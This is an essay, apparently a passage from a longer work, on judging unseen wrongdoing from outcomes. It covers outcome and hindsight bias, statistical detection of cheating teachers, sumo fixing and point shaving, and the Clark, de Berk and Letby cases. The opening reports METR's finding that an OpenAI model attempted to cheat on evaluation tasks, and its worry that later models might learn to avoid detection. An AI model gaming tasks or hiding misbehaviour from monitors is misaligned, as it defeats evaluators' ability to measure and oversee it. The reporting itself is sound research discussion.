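The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overestimates its ability if it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

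METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its strongest rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The estimates also depend on how much cheating METR detected. If some went unnoticed, even the 11.3-hour figure includes passes the model got by cheating. METR had access to the model's raw written reasoning, unlike someone who sees only the scores. It also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it observed may not hold elsewhere.

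METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, much of which was overt. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

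## When do people misjudge unseen conduct from its results?

People misjudge conduct when they treat its result as evidence about something they already know. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. The answer depends on a distinction from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which divides the information about a decision into three kinds. *Actor information* is known only to the decision maker, *judge information*, such as the outcome, only to the person who later judges the decision, and *joint information* to both.

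If a judge did not see the action, or lacks some of the information the actor had, the outcome can be fair evidence about what the judge is missing. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operation kills 8 per cent of patients if the surgeon has first carried out a check and 24 per cent if he has not, and that one surgeon in ten skips the check. When a patient dies, an observer who doesn't know whether the surgeon did the check can multiply the prior odds that he skipped it, 1/9, by a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability that he skipped it rises from 10 to 25 per cent.

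An observer who saw the surgeon do the check learns nothing about his conduct from the patient's death. If she also knows everything he knew about the patient, she should judge his decision to operate just as she would have if the patient had lived.

More generally, if K is everything the observer knows, an outcome E is evidence of a breach only if

P(E | breach, K) ≠ P(E | no breach, K)

When K already includes the action and what the agent knew, it determines whether there was a breach, so the outcome adds no information about the breach.

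This test applies only to judgments of the decision itself. Outcomes can matter for other reasons. The salesmen in the previous section, for example, lose their bonus after a failure even though the owner knows they prepared. Baron and Hershey also accept that it can make sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse, because judges rarely know what an actor knew, and severe harm is a clue to negligence.

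According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron criticised earlier studies for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of *affirming the consequent*, the fallacy of arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". But the probabilistic version is not always a fallacy. By Bayes' rule, the death in the surgeon example makes a skipped check more probable without proving it. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias, which seems right.

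### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* is the error of letting a decision's result change how one judges the decision when the result reveals nothing relevant about it. To test for this bias, Baron and Hershey gave participants the information the decision-maker had, and then told them the outcome.

In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

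The table shows how much higher participants in the first four experiments rated decisions that turned out well. The last column gives the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants, which makes results on different scales easier to compare.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Scale | Average difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
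| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery chosen by a physician | −30 to 30 | 4.97 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery chosen by the patient | −30 to 30 | 4.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 41 | Decisions about a cancer test | −30 to 30 | 3.50 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.91 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 25 | Physician's competence | 0 to 100 | 3.41 | 0.45 |

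Participants in the medical experiments may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. The gambles leave less room for this suspicion, because participants learned that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the gambler had no further relevant information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. His choice to gamble received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, his rating still depended on how the gamble would have turned out, at 15.1 when it would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

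Experiment 4 used medical cases again, with stricter instructions. Participants learned that the physician had no extra information and did not carry out the procedure, so a death could not be evidence of poor surgical skill. Baron and Hershey analysed ratings only from participants who said the outcome should not affect their ratings. The bias was smaller but still present.

In these experiments, the same person rated versions of a case that differed only in the outcome, which may have led them to think that the outcome mattered. The fifth experiment avoided this problem. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that they would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one condition, the classmate first chose the mystery deck and then switched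 to the ordinary one.

Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck contains more black cards. But when the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let him choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When he lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Many people let a decision's outcome affect how they judged it, even though they thought it shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in the first experiment whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, but they still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

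One possible explanation is that the result draws attention to certain arguments. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death may seem a stronger argument against operating than it did before. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of the arguments shifted this way only when a physician chose surgery, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some participants in the fourth experiment and its pilot study seemed to regard good luck as a lasting quality of a physician.

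Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps were 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the original experiment. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication of the 1988 paper.

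The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the design changed. In the original, many participants remembered their rating of the earlier version and repeated it, which reduced the gap.

Only 44 people in the replication said that the outcome probably or definitely should not count. They also rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so some may have understood a "correct" decision as one that worked out well. The replication confirms that outcomes strongly affect these ratings, but the gambles are better evidence that the effect is an error.

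Experienced people are also susceptible to outcome bias. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which professional pilots judged decisions such as landing in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions. In one version of the landing scenario the aircraft stopped safely, and in the other it overran the runway.

### When people give a result too little weight

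A bad result should usually make an observer more suspicious if she does not know everything the agent did. To find a bias, researchers therefore have to work out how much more suspicious she should be.

Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, studied how people judge auditors, who check companies' accounts, after a bad outcome. They used each participant's prior beliefs to calculate how probable negligence should seem given the outcome, and compared this figure with the participant's actual judgment. Participants reacted too strongly to the outcome when negligence should have seemed fairly improbable, and too weakly when it should have seemed probable. Peecher and Piercey call the second error *reverse outcome bias*, and attribute both errors to a tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

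Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, put the line between overestimating and underestimating at a probability of about 40 per cent. The surgeon's 25 per cent falls below it, so people might overestimate the chance that he skipped the check. If the true figure were 70 per cent, they might underestimate it. Most methods for making people rely less on outcomes reduced overestimation but made underestimation worse. Grenier and colleagues designed a method that reduced both, provided people used it early in deliberation.

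These results also make it harder to interpret studies that only compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. For example, Duh and Lin (2010), in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, found that Taiwanese judges who knew about a bad outcome rated an audit lower, and that the outcome had less effect on judges with more experience. The experienced judges may have been less biased, but a smaller reaction to the outcome is not always more accurate.

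### How hindsight makes an omission look careless

Outcome bias can affect a verdict even when the observer knows how probable the harm was. More often she has to estimate the probability, and knowing the outcome can distort her estimate. This distortion is called *hindsight bias*, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975.

Fischhoff's participants read descriptions of situations and estimated the probabilities of different outcomes. Some first learned what had happened, then guessed what people who didn't know would estimate. Their guesses for the reported outcome were higher than the estimates those people actually gave. They also judged different details to be relevant depending on which outcome they had learned about.

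The probability of harm matters because it helps determine whether an omission was careless. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, on which someone who failed to take a precaution may be liable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury without it, and L the loss the injury would cause. P must be the probability as it should have appeared before the accident. If a juror's estimate of P is too high, a precaution that wasn't worth its cost seems like one the defendant should have taken.

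In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this with 76 Stanford students. In their scenario, a city has built a drawbridge on a river that no boats use in winter. Ice or debris collecting under the bridge could cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. One group heard a 30-minute recording of a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator for the winter. Two other groups heard the same evidence presented as a trial, in which the city had hired nobody, a flood had damaged a bakery during the first winter, and the owner was suing.

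Of the students who decided beforehand, 24 per cent wanted the city to hire an operator. In the two trial groups, 56.9 per cent of students said it should have done so, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. The trial groups also estimated a higher probability of a flood.

In one of the trial groups, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have turned out, but this made no significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski report that earlier attempts to remove hindsight bias with warnings, rewards or appeals to try harder had also failed, though thinking about alternative outcomes had sometimes reduced it. A court could ask jurors to decide whether the defendant was negligent before telling them about the accident, but the trial itself would suggest to them that something had gone wrong.

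A flood can justify raising the estimate of the risk. Suppose an operator costs €70,000 a winter and a flood would cause €1 million of damage. Two equally credible studies put the probability of a flood each winter at 2 and 10 per cent. The city's best estimate is 6 per cent, so the expected loss is €60,000 and the city reasonably hires nobody. After a flood in the first winter, the second study is five times as credible as the first. The best estimate rises to about 8.7 per cent, and the city should hire an operator for the next winter. But the new figure should not be used to judge the earlier decision, because the city could not have known it then.

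In the drawbridge case, jurors know about the omission and have to decide whether it was careless. Hindsight can also lead people to infer an omission that nobody saw. Suppose a balcony collapses because of a crack that was already there when an inspection was due. Nobody knows whether the inspector came, but inspectors skip one inspection in ten. If careful inspectors miss half of such cracks, the probability that he skipped this one is

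0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 per cent

If inspectors miss only one crack in twenty, the probability that the inspector never came is 69 per cent. People who know what happened tend to overestimate how well others could have foreseen it. After the collapse, they may therefore think the crack was easy to see and conclude that the inspector probably never came.

### Does the wish to blame distort causal judgments?

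Outcome bias and hindsight bias can affect an observer who has nothing against the agent. Mark Alicke's *culpable control* account adds a motive to blame. On this account, people judge how much control someone had over an action and its consequences, but they also react immediately to bad motives, character and outcomes. If the reaction is negative, they look for reasons to blame the person, and may exaggerate that person's causal role or accept weaker evidence against them than they otherwise would.

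In Alicke's best-known experiment, published in 1992 as *Culpable Causation*, participants read about John, a young man who has a car accident while speeding home. In one version, he wants to hide an anniversary present before his parents see it, and in another, a vial of cocaine. Something else also contributes to the accident, such as another driver who ignores a stop sign. Participants named John as the main cause more often when he was hiding cocaine, although his speed and the accident were the same.

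By the test at the start of this section, this is a bias only if the driver's motive tells participants nothing about how he drove. They knew his speed but not how carefully he was watching the road, and some may have suspected that a man with cocaine at home was on drugs. This would fit the account in Nobes and colleagues (2023), in which judgments of unintentional harm depend strongly on how negligent people think the person was. But it's less clear why this suspicion would be strong enough to explain the whole effect.

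Some evidence for Alicke's view comes from how people judge severe accidents. Tostain and Lebreuilly (2008), in *Rational model and justification model in 'outcome bias'*, asked 126 students about a road accident. When the consequences were mild, the punishment students chose was linked to how responsible they thought the driver was. When the consequences were severe, the two were linked only if the order of the questions allowed students to use their judgment of responsibility to justify the punishment.

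Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle more directly tested the wish to blame in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019). Participants judged someone who had violated a norm, learned something new about the cause of the event or the person's state of mind, and judged again. If people are looking for reasons to blame, information that makes the person look worse should change their judgment more than information that makes the person look better.

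Monroe and Malle found that participants in their first four experiments, who included students, internet users and members of the local community, raised and lowered blame to a similar extent. Stronger information led to larger changes. They found the same pattern in the fifth experiment, in which participants had to do another mental task at the same time.

Monroe and Malle explain this by the social harm that an accusation can do to both the accuser and the accused. Because of this harm, other people expect the accuser to justify the accusation, which gives her a reason to consider the evidence fairly. In their sixth experiment, they relaxed this demand, and biases appeared.

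These studies are strong evidence against the idea that people generally hold on to blame once they have assigned it. They are weaker evidence against Alicke's claim about causal judgments, because people who start by exaggerating what someone caused can still revise their blame evenly. The participants were also given the new facts directly, whereas an observer of unseen conduct has to infer them, so a wish to blame has more opportunity to influence the result.

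In the experiments by Davis and colleagues, people did fairly well at using blame to work out what had happened. If Monroe and Malle are right about the demand for justification, a listener who does this should consider whether the accuser expects to have to defend the blame. A colleague's complaint at a formal hearing would then be better evidence than the same complaint made anonymously, provided the colleague knows as much in both cases. But having to give reasons does not prevent every error, as the wrongful convictions in the next section show.

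## How accurate has the inference been in real investigations?

Investigators rarely learn whether they inferred an unseen act correctly, because they would need independent evidence of what happened. An exception came in 2002, when the Chicago public schools let two economists pick out classrooms where somebody had probably tampered with an exam, and then retested the pupils.

### Teachers who altered test answers

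In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) studied a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics that Chicago's pupils take every May. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back some pupils with low scores. School staff therefore had a reason to raise scores, and they had an opportunity because they cleaned stray marks off the answer sheets before sending them in.

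The researchers had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000. They looked for two signs of cheating. One was a jump in scores that disappeared the next year. Pupils usually keep some of what a good teacher has taught them, but if a teacher has only altered their answers, they have nothing to keep. For each class, Jacob and Levitt ranked the pupils' gains from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and calculated

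fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class with average gains in both years scores 0.5, and one with the largest gain this year and the smallest next year scores 2.

The other sign was a set of answers that the pupils were unlikely to have given on their own. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to predict their answers. They then measured how unlikely the class's most unusual block of identical answers was, how similar the pupils' answers were overall, and whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions. They also looked for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

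Either sign can have an innocent cause. A good teacher may be followed by a bad one, and pupils may give similar answers because they have all spent months on fractions. In most classes the two signs were almost unrelated, but the frequency of large fluctuations jumped among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt assumed that without cheating, the weak relationship would have held in these classes too, and they attributed the excess to cheating.

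Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 classes have very suspicious answers and that, based on ordinary classes, we would expect 60 of them to have large fluctuations without cheating. If 260 have large fluctuations, about 200 probably cheated, but the calculation does not show which ones.

Jacob and Levitt estimated from statistical evidence that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes each year, depending on where they set the cut-offs. They could not tell whether somebody had changed the answer sheets, given pupils answers during the exam or taught them the questions beforehand, or whether a teacher or an administrator was responsible.

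To measure how often a method for detecting cheating teachers makes mistakes, researchers altered real test answers on a computer. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the change only 4 per cent of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected the change just under 60 per cent of the time. They also simulated a good teacher who had honestly raised the scores of half the class by six questions, and the method wrongly labelled this teacher a cheat 2 per cent of the time.

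A 2 per cent error rate can still produce many false accusations. If a school system had 1,000 good teachers and 100 cheats, a method that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the good teachers and caught half the cheats would flag 20 good teachers and 50 cheats, so two in seven of the accused would be innocent.

Other patterns supported the estimate. Classes that looked suspicious on one other part of the exam were about ten times as likely to look suspicious on a given part as classes that looked suspicious on no others. After the new policies came in, suspected cheating rose in low-scoring classes but not in high-scoring ones. It was also 65 per cent less common in mixed-grade classes, where a cheat would have had to handle two different exams.

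### Testing the pupils again

The best evidence comes from the retest described in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the spring 2002 exam, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of it and kept the answer sheets under guard. Jacob and Levitt chose classes they suspected of cheating, classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and classes picked at random. The table gives average results in points. A pupil typically gains about 15 points a year.

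| Why the class was chosen | Classes | Reading gain before retest | Reading change at retest | Maths change at retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gain | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

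These results would have been hard to interpret without the last two groups. Pupils may have made less effort on the retest because staff told them it would not affect them, but that should have lowered scores in every group. Unusually large gains also tend to shrink on another test because they are partly due to luck. The classes with large gains and normal answers show that this effect was small.

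The method was not perfect. None of the presumed good teachers' classes fell by more than seven points in reading. More than four fifths of the most suspicious classes did, but the rest did not. In mathematics, the most suspicious classes still had above-average gains after the retest. Jacob and Levitt think they had included some good teachers in that group by mistake. They had to choose the classes before the next year's scores existed, so they relied more on large gains, which good teachers also produce.

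Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a fall in scores on the retest much better than the other measures did. Blocks of identical answers, which look especially damning, were a fairly weak predictor.

Officials investigated the 29 classes whose scores fell most on the retest, visiting schools and checking answer sheets for erasures. They had good reason to do so, since a fall in scores could show that the first result was inflated but not who had inflated it. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the investigation led to the firing of six teachers and reprimands for three principals.

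### Sumo wrestlers who needed one more win

No one can rerun an old sumo match under supervision, so *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) tested whether match fixing explained the results better than honest effort did.

In Japan's top sumo divisions, each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler with eight wins is sure to rise in the rankings, and one with only seven drops. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, while any other win is worth about three, and Duggan and Levitt estimate that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses on the last day therefore gains much more by winning than an opponent with eight wins loses by being beaten.

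Duggan and Levitt analysed about 32,000 sumo bouts from January 1989 to January 2000. They found that 12.2 per cent of wrestlers finished a tournament with seven wins and 26.0 per cent with eight. If every bout were an even contest, each figure would be 19.6 per cent. On the last day, wrestlers who needed an eighth win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

If fixing explained this whole difference, about half of these bouts would be fixed. Among 100 otherwise even bouts, the man who needed the win would take all 50 fixed ones and half of the other 50, or 75 in all.

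But a wrestler who needs a win may also try harder. Duggan and Levitt looked for results that the two explanations would predict differently. If an opponent loses on purpose, he may expect the favour back. When the same two men next met, the wrestler who had needed the earlier win won about 7 percentage points less often than expected. By their following meeting, results were back to normal. The drop occurred only if he had won the earlier bout, and so might have owed his opponent a favour. Extra effort could explain the first win, but not why the winner then did worse against the same man.

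The advantage also disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting match-fixing allegations. Wrestlers still needed their eighth win, so they should have tried just as hard. Results also varied between *stables*, the groups in which wrestlers live and train. A wrestler who needed a win was more likely to get it if wrestlers who needed a win also did well in other bouts between the same two stables. Duggan and Levitt take this as a sign that some stables had agreed to help each other.

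Some of the tests are less convincing than others. A wrestler who needed a win had no advantage against an opponent competing for a prize. This fits the idea that such an opponent would refuse to lose on purpose, but the prize would also give him an honest reason to fight harder. Two other predictions received little support. Wrestlers who met more often were not more successful at getting the wins they needed, and those near retirement were not clearly less successful.

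Two former wrestlers provided evidence from outside the match records by publicly naming 29 men as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met and one needed the win, his win rate was 26 percentage points higher than usual. Wrestlers who needed the win had no statistically significant advantage in bouts involving a supposedly honest wrestler. The former wrestlers may have based some accusations on results they had noticed, in which case the lists are not completely independent evidence. But they also had inside knowledge that the economists lacked.

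Further confirmation came in 2011, when Japanese police found text messages in which wrestlers arranged the results of bouts. The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its March tournament and punished more than twenty people. The messages show that match fixing took place in the sport, as the statistics had suggested, but they concerned later bouts and so do not prove that anyone fixed a particular match in the 1990s.

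### Basketball teams that won by too little

American college basketball shows what can happen without a suitable comparison. Bookmakers set a *point spread*, roughly the margin by which they expect the stronger team to win. A bet on the favourite wins only if the team *covers* the spread, meaning it wins by more than that margin. Gamblers can therefore bribe the favourite's players to win by less, which is called *point shaving*. The players can take the bribe and still win the game.

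In *Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers looked for evidence of this in the results. According to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006), he examined 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. Favourites as a whole covered the spread 50.01 per cent of the time, but those favoured by at least 12 points did so only 48.37 per cent of the time. These strong favourites also fell just short of the spread unusually often. In an interview with KSUT, *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers said that for a ten-point spread, for example, he would compare how often teams won by 11 or 12 points with how often they won by eight or nine.

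He concluded that about 6 per cent of strong favourites had shaved points. *Widespread corruption in sports gambling* reports his estimate that corruption affected at least 1 per cent of all games.

Calculating such a figure requires knowing how the margins would look without corruption. Wolfers assumed that honest teams were equally likely to finish above and below the spread by a given amount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong favourites finish just below the spread in 530 games and just above it in 470. If honest teams would split 500 to 500, point shaving could have moved 30 games from above the spread to below it. But if honest teams would also split 530 to 470, the results are no evidence of point shaving.

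Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern in games where point shaving was implausible. Some of these games had no betting line, so gamblers had no published spread to bet against. For these, the researchers estimated the favourite's winning margin from ratings of the teams' strength, according to *No Foul* (2006), a University of Illinois news release about an earlier version of the study. Favourites still won by slightly less than the estimate more often than by slightly more.

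Bernhardt and Heston think the cause is ordinary strategy. A team with a small lead near the end may hold the ball to use up time, which gives both teams fewer chances to score. Stalling helps the team win but makes it less likely to beat a large spread. A team that is far ahead doesn't need to do this. The distribution of margins can therefore be lopsided even if every player is honest.

*Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal ingame adjustments* (2018) tests this explanation in another way. It uses first-half scoring to model teams that care only about winning, then simulates their final margins. The simulated margins show the patterns that others had taken as evidence of point shaving.

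The spread may also be a poor measure of what an honest team would do. Borghesi, Paul and Weinbach (2010), in *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving*, point out that gamblers prefer to bet on favourites. Bookmakers can profit from this by setting the spread a little too high, and favourites will then fall short of it more than half the time.

There is some evidence for Wolfers' explanation. Diemer and Leeds (2010), in *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball*, found stronger signs of point shaving when players had more reason to do it, but that it was not a significant factor in post-season games, where they had less reason. This comparison is closer to the ones in the sumo study, but the result could also reflect differences in how teams play after the regular season. According to *A case study in sports law analytics*, most later research contradicted Wolfers' claim.

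None of this shows that point shaving is rare, and courts have dealt with real cases. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2025) noted in October that federal investigators of sports gambling were reportedly looking at college basketball. But Wolfers' statistical pattern would be good evidence of point shaving only if corrupt games produced it much more often than honest ones, and Bernhardt and Heston found it in games where there was little reason to suspect corruption.

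### Sally Clark

In the Chicago schools and in sumo, somebody stood to gain from the unusual result. Investigators have less information about a death, because they may not know whether anyone acted. When two or more people die in similar circumstances, the number of deaths can itself start to look like evidence of murder.

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, one in 1996 and the other in 1998. In 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering them. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. The figure came from a study that put the chance of one cot death in a low-risk family at 1 in 8,543, and from multiplying this number by itself:

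1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

The multiplication is correct only if a first death doesn't change the chance of a second. But brothers share genes and a home, either of which might contribute to both deaths. If a second cot death were ten times as likely after a first, the figure would be about 1 in 7.3 million. The calculation also allowed for facts that made cot death less likely, such as the absence of smokers, but not for boys' greater risk.

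The figure was an estimate of P(two deaths | no murder), but the jury had to consider P(no murder | two deaths), the probability that Clark was innocent given the deaths. Treating the first as the second is known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*, and it would be an error even if the figure were correct.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one family in a million loses two babies to unexplained natural causes and one in five million loses two babies to murder. Among ten million families, there will be about ten pairs of natural deaths and two pairs of murders. If a family has lost two babies and nothing else distinguishes the two explanations, the probability that the deaths were natural is 10/12, or 83 per cent, because two natural deaths, though extremely unusual, are still more common than two murders.

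In *Multiple Sudden Infant Deaths* (2004), the mathematician Ray Hill used real data to estimate that double cot deaths were between 4.5 and 9 times as common as double murders of infants. This ratio is only a starting point for judging a particular family, because medical evidence can change the odds in either direction.

Clark lost her first appeal in 2000. In 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed her convictions, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed bacterial test results from her second son that raised the possibility of a natural death. The judges added that the bad statistics used at her trial would probably also have been a ground for allowing the appeal if the defence had fully argued the point.

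### Lucia de Berk

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk came under suspicion after a baby died at a hospital in The Hague in 2001. Managers checked past records and found she had been on duty during many other deaths and medical emergencies. A court convicted her of four murders in 2003, and an appeal court convicted her of seven in 2004. At the first trial, a statistical expert gave a probability of 1 in 342 million that a nurse would be present at so many incidents by chance.

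The expert had calculated a separate probability for each of three wards and multiplied them. Meester, Collins and colleagues criticised this in *On the (Ab)use of Statistics in the Legal Case against the Nurse Lucia de B.* (2006). Each number was the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and the product of several such probabilities can be tiny even if nothing unusual has happened. For example, if a nurse has worked on 20 wards, and on each had a one in two chance of seeing at least as many incidents as she did, her record is ordinary, but multiplying the 20 probabilities gives about one in a million.

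The calculation also assumed that every shift was equally likely to have an incident and that nurses differed only in how many shifts they worked. But nurses may work at different times of day, and some may look after sicker patients. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong later showed that such differences can make the observed number of incidents much less surprising.

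A more basic problem was how the hospital decided which incidents to count. Suppose a ward has 40 emergencies in a year, and one innocent nurse works a quarter of the shifts. (The figures are again invented.) About ten of the emergencies will happen while she is there. After a death raises suspicion, doctors look through her ten cases and decide that eight were suspicious, but they never examine the other 30 as closely. All eight suspicious incidents then occurred on her shifts. The chance of this looks like

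(1/4)⁸ = 1/65,536

although the only thing that produced the pattern was the way the doctors chose the cases. If they had used the same standard for all 40, they might have found 32 suspicious incidents, eight of them on her shifts.

Something similar happened in the de Berk investigation. People classified incidents after she had become a suspect, and her presence could affect how suspicious an incident seemed. The hospital could have compared its total deaths with those in earlier years. On the ward where the investigation began, six children died in the three years when de Berk worked there, and seven had died in the three years before. These figures do not rule out murder, since other causes of death may have become less common, but they do not show the additional deaths one would expect from a serial killer.

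The appeal court said it had not relied on a statistical calculation. It convicted de Berk on medical evidence, especially signs that one baby had been poisoned with the heart drug digoxin. Once it considered some murders proven, it accepted weaker evidence for the rest, so any mistake about those first cases carried over to the others. Further medical investigation supported a natural explanation for the baby's death, and in 2010 a court acquitted her of all the killings.

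### Safeguards for medical investigations

The Royal Statistical Society's *Healthcare Serial Killer or Coincidence?* (2022) proposes ways to avoid these errors. Investigators should define what counts as a suspicious incident, and which period they will examine, without tailoring the definition to a suspect. The experts who classify the incidents should not know who was on duty. Investigators should then examine every incident that meets the definition, including those when the suspect was absent.

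The report also recommends that investigators look for other explanations of a rise in deaths, such as changes in staffing or in how ill patients are. They should consult statisticians and medical experts early. If somebody presents a probability in court, it should be clear how well the evidence fits both guilt and innocence.

Hiding the staff rota from the medical experts addresses a problem that better calculations cannot solve. In the invented ward, a statistician given only the list of eight suspicious incidents could not have known that the doctors had neglected the other 30. The safeguard does not help if all the experts share the same mistaken idea about what causes a certain kind of collapse. It also cannot separate the effects of a nurse's actions from those of other differences between her shifts and everybody else's.

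### Lucy Letby

The Society published its report in September 2022, the month before the trial of the English nurse Lucy Letby began. In August 2023 a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and 2016. In July 2024 a second jury convicted her of another attempted murder. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in both cases.

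The prosecution showed jurors a chart of the staff on duty during each alleged attack, and only Letby was marked present for all of them. Some statisticians say that the chart left out other deaths and collapses, and that people may have selected the incidents with her presence in mind. Defenders of the convictions reply that the prosecution did not put a probability on the pattern. It relied on medical experts who said that somebody had injected babies with air or given them insulin, and on Letby's handwritten notes and other evidence of her behaviour.

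In February 2025 an international panel led by the neonatologist Shoo Lee said it had found no evidence of murder, and attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. Lawyers for the babies' families rejected its conclusions. The Court of Appeal had already heard Lee's evidence about the signs of air in the bloodstream and had not accepted it as a reason to allow an appeal.

Letby's lawyers applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal if there is a real possibility that the court will overturn the conviction. The Commission was still reviewing the application at the start of 2026. A new analysis of the chart would probably not end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how the babies died and therefore about which events belong on it.

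### Why some investigations were more reliable

Jacob and Levitt could check their suspicions with a retest, which had played no part in raising them. If the suspected teachers had been honest, their pupils would have kept most of their marks. The hospital in the de Berk case had no such test. It looked through the records of a nurse it already suspected, and it could easily have found more suspicious cases that way even if she had harmed no one.

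Duggan and Levitt could not repeat the wrestling matches, but they identified an innocent explanation and worked out what else should be true if it were correct. The jury in Clark's trial heard how rare two natural deaths were, but not how rare two murders were. Wolfers had a figure for honest games, but he based it on an assumption about symmetry that comparison games later suggested was wrong.

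The successful studies also had an easier task, because they mainly estimated how common cheating was among many classes or bouts. A criminal court has to decide whether one person is guilty, and being right on average does not make up for a false conviction.

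## Is a high probability of wrongdoing enough to blame someone?

A man named Byrne was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from a window above it and seriously injured him. He sued the dealer, Boadle, for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. According to the English Reports' *Byrne v. Boadle*, no witness knew why the barrel had fallen. One did not see it until it hit Byrne, another saw it falling but not what started it, and Byrne remembered nothing.

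The trial judge ruled that there was no evidence of negligence for a jury to consider. Before four appeal judges in November 1863, Boadle's barrister argued that the dealer's men might have taken the utmost care, or that the buyer's men might have been lowering the barrel. The judges found for Byrne. Chief Baron Pollock said that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that making an injured passer-by call witnesses from the warehouse would be preposterous. Boadle therefore had to prove any innocent explanation.

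This was a discovered breach, since the judges concluded that somebody at the shop had been careless without knowing what that person had done.

### When an accident is evidence of negligence

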